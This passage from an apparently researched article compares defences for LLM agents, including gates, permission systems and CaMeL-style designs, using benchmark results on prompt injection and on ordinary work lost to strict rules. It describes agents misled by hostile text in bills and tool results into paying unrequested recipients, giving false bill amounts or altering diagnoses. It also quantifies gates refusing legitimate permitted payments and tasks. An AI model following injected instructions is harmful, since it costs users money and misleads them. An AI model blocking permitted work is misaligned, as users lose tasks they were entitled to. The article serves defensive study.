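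Weak models generally gain more from a layer. With NOMOS, airline task success rose by 24.0 points for Llama, which started at 22.8%, and by 8.4 points for Gemma, which started at 39.2%. PolicyGuard's gains in pass^4 ranged from 16 points for the small GPT 5.4-mini to 6 for Sonnet. Strong models can still benefit, however, and hand-written gates added about 10 points to GPT-5.2's success.

As the model improves, the gate's own mistakes matter more. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 changes, and the gate stops every forbidden one but also refuses 2% of the permitted ones:

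| Agent | Forbidden changes stopped | Permitted changes refused |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, with 300 forbidden proposals | 300 | 14 |
| Strong, with 10 forbidden proposals | 10 | About 20 |

The same gate is clearly worthwhile for the weak agent, but for the strong one only if a forbidden change does at least twice as much harm as a mistaken refusal. That is likely for payments and deletions, but less likely for changes the company can easily reverse. ToolGuard's results fit this pattern, since it raised GPT 5.4's pass^4 by 6 points and lowered Sonnet's by 14.

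A builder who switches to a new model should therefore repeat the test with and without the gate. The rules may not need to change, since Yu and colleagues used the same ten airline rules for Gemma and Llama. If the new model rarely breaks a rule without the gate, and most of the calls blocked under that rule should have been allowed, the builder can narrow the rule or set it to log calls without blocking them.

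## Hostile text in tool results, and the cost of strict rules to ordinary work

The violations in earlier sections were mostly the agent's own mistakes, but an outsider can also cause them. In a prompt injection, an outsider puts instructions in text that the agent reads while working, such as an email or a web page. The model reads them in the same context as its real instructions and may follow them.

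A gate can still refuse a tool call prompted by hostile text, because it checks the call and not the reasoning behind it. This works only if the gate takes its facts from sources the hostile text can't change and its rule separates harmful calls from legitimate ones. The second condition is often harder to meet, because an attack and an ordinary task can lead to calls that look the same.

### One payment rule and four payments

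In AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent manages a simulated bank account. Yu and colleagues wrote a one-page policy for it, which NOMOS compiled into three rules. The main rule allows a payment only if the user named the recipient or the recipient already appears in the account's transaction history. The other two block passwords that didn't come from the user and changes the user didn't request in any message.

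Suppose the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file but doesn't give an account number. The table shows how the gate would treat this payment and three others:

| Proposed payment | Did the user name the recipient? | In the transaction history? | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| To an account given in hostile text inside the bill | No | No | Refuses |
| To the account printed on a genuine bill from a new supplier | No | No | Refuses |
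| To a new account that the user typed into the chat | Yes | No | Allows |
| To someone the user has paid before, because hostile text ordered it | No | Yes | Allows |

An agent that refuses to pay any account number found only in a tool result prevents theft when an attacker has planted the number. The same rule also blocks payments the user wants, because a new supplier's account number often appears only on its bill.

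The last row shows a gap in the policy. In 8 of 288 attacked runs, the agent responded to hostile text by paying someone in the transaction history instead of the attacker. With Llama-3.3-70B as the agent, this happened in 11 of 140 runs, and on one task where the user had only asked a question, the agent made $40,000 of payments. These runs don't count as successful attacks because the attacker received nothing, but the user still lost money. A stricter rule, which Yu and colleagues haven't tested, would tie each payment to a request for that particular payment.

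The history can also mislead the gate, because an attacker who sends the user a small payment might then appear in it as a known counterparty. A builder can reduce this risk by counting only people the user has paid.

### Results on the banking tasks

Yu and colleagues ran the 16 banking tasks with an agent based on Gemma 4 26B. They paired each task with nine attacker goals and ran every pair twice. They then ran each task three times with no attack, and benign utility is task success in these runs.

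| Defence | Attack success | Task success under attack | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Mark tool results as untrusted | 36.5% | 66.0% | 77.1% |
| Repeat the user's request after each tool call | 31.9% | 66.0% | 83.3% |
| Remove tools that the task shouldn't need | 11.8% | 49.7% | 58.3% |
| Progent, with generated policies | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

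Marking the text and repeating the request had little effect on ordinary work, but about a third of attacks still succeeded. No attacks succeeded under NOMOS. The agent still attempted the attacker's call in 122 of the 288 runs, but the gate refused it every time.

The benign figures are less certain because there are only 16 tasks. Progent's loss of 16.7 points is unlikely to be due to chance (95% interval 4.2 to 31.2), but NOMOS's loss of 8.3 points and the gap between the two systems could be. In the 48 attack-free runs, the NOMOS gate refused only three calls. Two were payments of a genuine bill, and the third was a refund the agent had misdirected. The rest of NOMOS's loss came from runs in which the gate refused nothing.

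### Permission from the request or from a standing policy

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) bases its permissions on the user's request instead of a standing policy. A model revises these permissions as tool results arrive, while a deterministic program checks each call. A solver compares each revision with the previous version, and Progent automatically applies those that only remove permissions, but someone has to approve any that add them.

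In their example, a user asks the agent to do a to-do list that a colleague has emailed. The initial permissions cover only a search for that email. The list turns out to include posting a message on Slack, so the permissions have to expand. Hostile text in another email might then lead the model to request permission to email an outsider. The solver detects both expansions but can't distinguish the legitimate one, so security depends on whoever approves them. Only 6% of revisions needed approval.

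Shi and colleagues report that Progent cut the attack success rate across AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% even when the system automatically approved every expansion of permissions. The rate fell to zero when a person reviewed the permissions.

In Yu and colleagues' banking test, 16 attacks got past Progent, all in tasks where the request didn't name the recipient's account, as with the "like last month" bill described earlier. Twelve were in two bill-paying tasks, and four involved refunds to someone in the transaction history. NOMOS's standing policy applies however the user words the request, and its gate refused all 37 attempts to pay the attacker in the same tasks. In one task it also refused the genuine bill, so the task wasn't completed.

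Other tests also suggest that the source of permission matters. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks, found that attacks tended to succeed more often when users left more for the agent to decide. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), no attack succeeded against Progent with handwritten policies. Progent can therefore stop these attacks if the policy restricts the right argument.

### A policy written for the test

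AgentDojo doesn't include written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote their own, knowing which attacks the gate would face. They also revised the banking policy once. The first version required a separate confirmation, but AgentDojo's user sends only one message, so the gate blocked legitimate changes. The revised version requires the user to ask for the change in their own messages. They looked only at attack-free runs when they revised it, but the 70.8% benign utility therefore comes from tasks they had already used to adjust the policy.

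Some evidence suggests that the rules aren't tailored to individual attacks. Seven of the nine attacker goals depend on who receives a payment, so one rule covers most of them. The attacks also never succeeded with Llama as the agent, or with Gemma when the hostile text falsely claimed that the user had approved the change. But Yu and colleagues wrote this last, harder attack themselves, and an independent team might find a weakness they missed.

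### Tasks that act on what the agent reads

Yu and colleagues also wrote policies for AgentDojo's other three task sets, which cover Slack, travel, and office work with email, calendars and files. The arrows show the effect of adding the gate. The last column is calculated from these results, assuming one run in 100 contains an attack like those in the test.

| Tasks | Attack success | Benign utility | Ordinary tasks lost per attack prevented |
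|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 70.8% | About 18 |
| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% | About 77 |
| Office work | 7.3% → 0.0% | 87.5% → 65.0% | About 305 |
| Slack | 70.5% → 0.0% | 90.5% → 14.3% | About 107 |

In 10,000 banking runs, for example, 100 would contain an attack, and the gate would stop about 46.5 of these from succeeding. It would also cause about 825 failures among the other 9,900 runs, or about 18 for each attack prevented. The losses in banking and travel could be due to chance, so those two ratios are especially uncertain. A stolen payment can easily do more harm than leaving the user to pay 18 bills by hand. Losing 305 office tasks to prevent one attack is much harder to justify, unless the attack would be very damaging.

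The gate interferes most with ordinary work when the agent finds the target of its action by reading. Banking users usually name the person they want to pay, or have a past transaction with them. But a Slack user might ask the agent to summarise an article that a colleague posted and send the summary to the team. The agent then has to open a link that the user never named, which is also what an attacker might want it to do. A rule that allows only targets the user named therefore blocks both the user's request and the attack.

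An error in one compiled rule shows this trade-off within a single set of Slack rules. The rule was meant to check the recipient, but several of the tools it guarded have no argument called `recipient`, so it never blocked them. With this fault, attack success was 14.3% and benign utility was 57.1%. After the compiler repaired the rule, attack success fell to 0.0%, but benign utility also fell to 14.3%.

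Four of the five successful attacks in the travel domain only required the agent to recommend something in its reply, so there was no tool call to refuse.

### The same trade-off inside models and filters

Defences that act on the text itself can also interfere with ordinary work. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) added text to harmless tool results and tested whether models followed it as an instruction or used it as information. The models resisted following it as an instruction in 94% to 100% of cases. But a 70-billion-parameter model trained to resist injections had become safer largely by ignoring content, and it used the text properly as information in only 31.7% of cases, compared with 72.6% for Gemini 3 Flash.

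*AutoDojo* tested a filter called PIGuard with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The filter stopped all the standard attacks but reduced benign utility from 89.5% to 54.4%. When the benchmark generated attacks tailored to the filter, 8.2% succeeded.

Some newer models already resist the standard attacks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) adapted AgentDojo for groups of agents and ran 949 attacks on each model with no added defence. The attacks succeeded in 36.1% of runs against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill et al. caution that this doesn't show GPT-5.5 is immune, because attackers who adapt to a model have had some success against every frontier model in a large test.

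As with the agent's own mistakes, a strict gate is harder to justify for everyday work when the model is strong. For payments and other serious actions, it still provides protection that doesn't depend on the model resisting a new attack.

### Read-only permissions on DTap

A builder can make a gate even stricter by permitting no changes at all. Sankar and colleagues did this with LeanGuard on DTap, whose tasks cover areas such as travel, finance and medicine. They let the agents read the customer's own records and public data, but gave them no permission to write. The harmful instruction comes in the user's message in a direct attack and in material the agent reads in an indirect one.

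| Domain | Benign success | Direct attack success | Indirect attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 75.1% → 75.3% | 55.1% → 2.4% | 13.0% → 1.2% |
| Customer service | 71.1% → 29.0% | 72.4% → 7.2% | 20.9% → 10.8% |
| Travel | 66.6% → 0.0% | 64.3% → 0.0% | 19.8% → 9.7% |
| Finance | 86.7% → 0.0% | 35.6% → 0.0% | 27.6% → 0.0% |
| Medical | 45.9% → 0.3% | 53.8% → 14.2% | 41.2% → 2.0% |
| All seven domains | 53.1% → 12.5% | 57.9% → 5.9% | 22.3% → 3.8% |

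Telecom showed no drop in task success because its ordinary tasks rarely require the agent to change data. In travel and finance, no ordinary task succeeded, because an agent without write permission can't make a booking or a trade.

Nearly all of the lost tasks failed because of these permissions. Sankar and colleagues examined 1,918 ordinary tasks that agents completed without the guard but failed with it. In 992, LeanGuard had blocked the agent from registering a patient, and in 810 it had first blocked another change that the agent had no permission to make. The drop to 12.5% therefore mainly reflects running agents in read-only mode. The same gate reduced task success only slightly on τ²-bench, where its policies permitted legitimate changes. The read-only restriction also means that the attack results overstate how well LeanGuard would protect a travel agent that was allowed to make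 bookings.

Even in read-only mode, 289 attacks succeeded. LeanGuard allowed no data changes in any of them, and the harm was in what the agent wrote. For example, agents gave customers a false bill amount, asked for passport details under a pretext, or altered a diagnosis.

### Separating the plan from the data

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, takes a different approach. It keeps hostile text away from the model that decides what to do. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its parts, which would handle the bill like this:

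1. A privileged model sees the user's request but not the bill. It writes a short program that reads the file, extracts the account number and amount, and makes the payment.
2. A second, quarantined model reads the bill and returns those two values. It has no tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with where it came from and who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, a policy uses these labels to allow or refuse the call.

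Hostile text in the bill can't add a second payment, because the privileged model wrote the program without seeing the bill. The text could still trick the quarantined model into returning the attacker's account number, so CaMeL also needs the policy in step 4. That policy has the same problem as the NOMOS rule, because a genuine account number and a false one both come from the bill.

Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces task success vary widely. According to Yu and colleagues, its developers' main result was 77% task success with CaMeL and 84% without, and the loss ranged from 3 to 32 points across six model set-ups. *AgentSys* (2026) and *SecureClaw* (2026) later tested CaMeL on AgentDojo and found a larger loss, with benign utility of only about 30%, though no attacks succeeded. The two papers' own systems let under 1% of attacks succeed and had benign utility of 64% and 61%, respectively,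 so a builder who accepts a small remaining risk may get an agent that completes many more ordinary tasks.

The drop in task success also depends on the model. On a set of multi-agent industrial tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced success by an average of 21.6 points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. They first had to add descriptions of what each tool returns, because the privileged model writes code to handle results it never sees.

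Most of the remaining failures occurred because the agent needed a step it could identify only after reading something. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan as it goes. They built 60 tasks that all require this and also contain helpful third-party instructions, such as a checkout page telling the agent to log in first. On these tasks, CaMeL's fixed plans caused severe losses, and Progent had difficulty setting accurate permissions for the larger set of tools. AgentDojo results may therefore understate how much strict designs hinder open-ended work.

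### Successors to CaMeL

CaMeLoT, one of several 2026 systems that extend CaMeL, checks the privileged model's program before any tool runs. Suppose a security team requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. If the program could reach that action without approval, CaMeLoT rejects the program and returns the faulty path so the model can add the approval step. CaMeL alone would detect the problem only when the program reached the action, perhaps after a long investigation.

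Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent gives work to another, even if both agents use CaMeL. In their test, the first agent put text from a database into its instructions to the second, which then treated hostile text as a trusted request. Their version, multi-CaMeL, sends the instructions and the data separately. In their adapted version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL, and 0% with multi-CaMeL. On the industrial tasks, multi-CaMeL lowered task success by a further 3.2 points on average.

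*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted the design for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The privileged model has to plan for pop-ups, failed clicks and other events it can't see, so its programs contain many alternative branches. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. Hostile content can't add new actions to the program, but it can mislead the model that reads the screen and send the program down the wrong branch.

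### Asking the user about a new payee

Some tasks, such as paying a new supplier's bill, require an agent to act on text it can't trust. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) says the deepest open problem for these defences is determining which such tasks can be made secure. CaMeL asks the user in these cases, but an attacker can try to deceive the user too, and people who receive many requests may approve them without reading them.

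For bills, a company could limit these requests by keeping a register of suppliers whose account details staff have checked. The gate would allow a payment if the bill's account number matched the register, and require the user's approval only for new or changed accounts. The host should show the user the account number itself, not the agent's description of it. The user also needs a way to check the account number without relying on the bill, such as calling the supplier on a phone number they already have.
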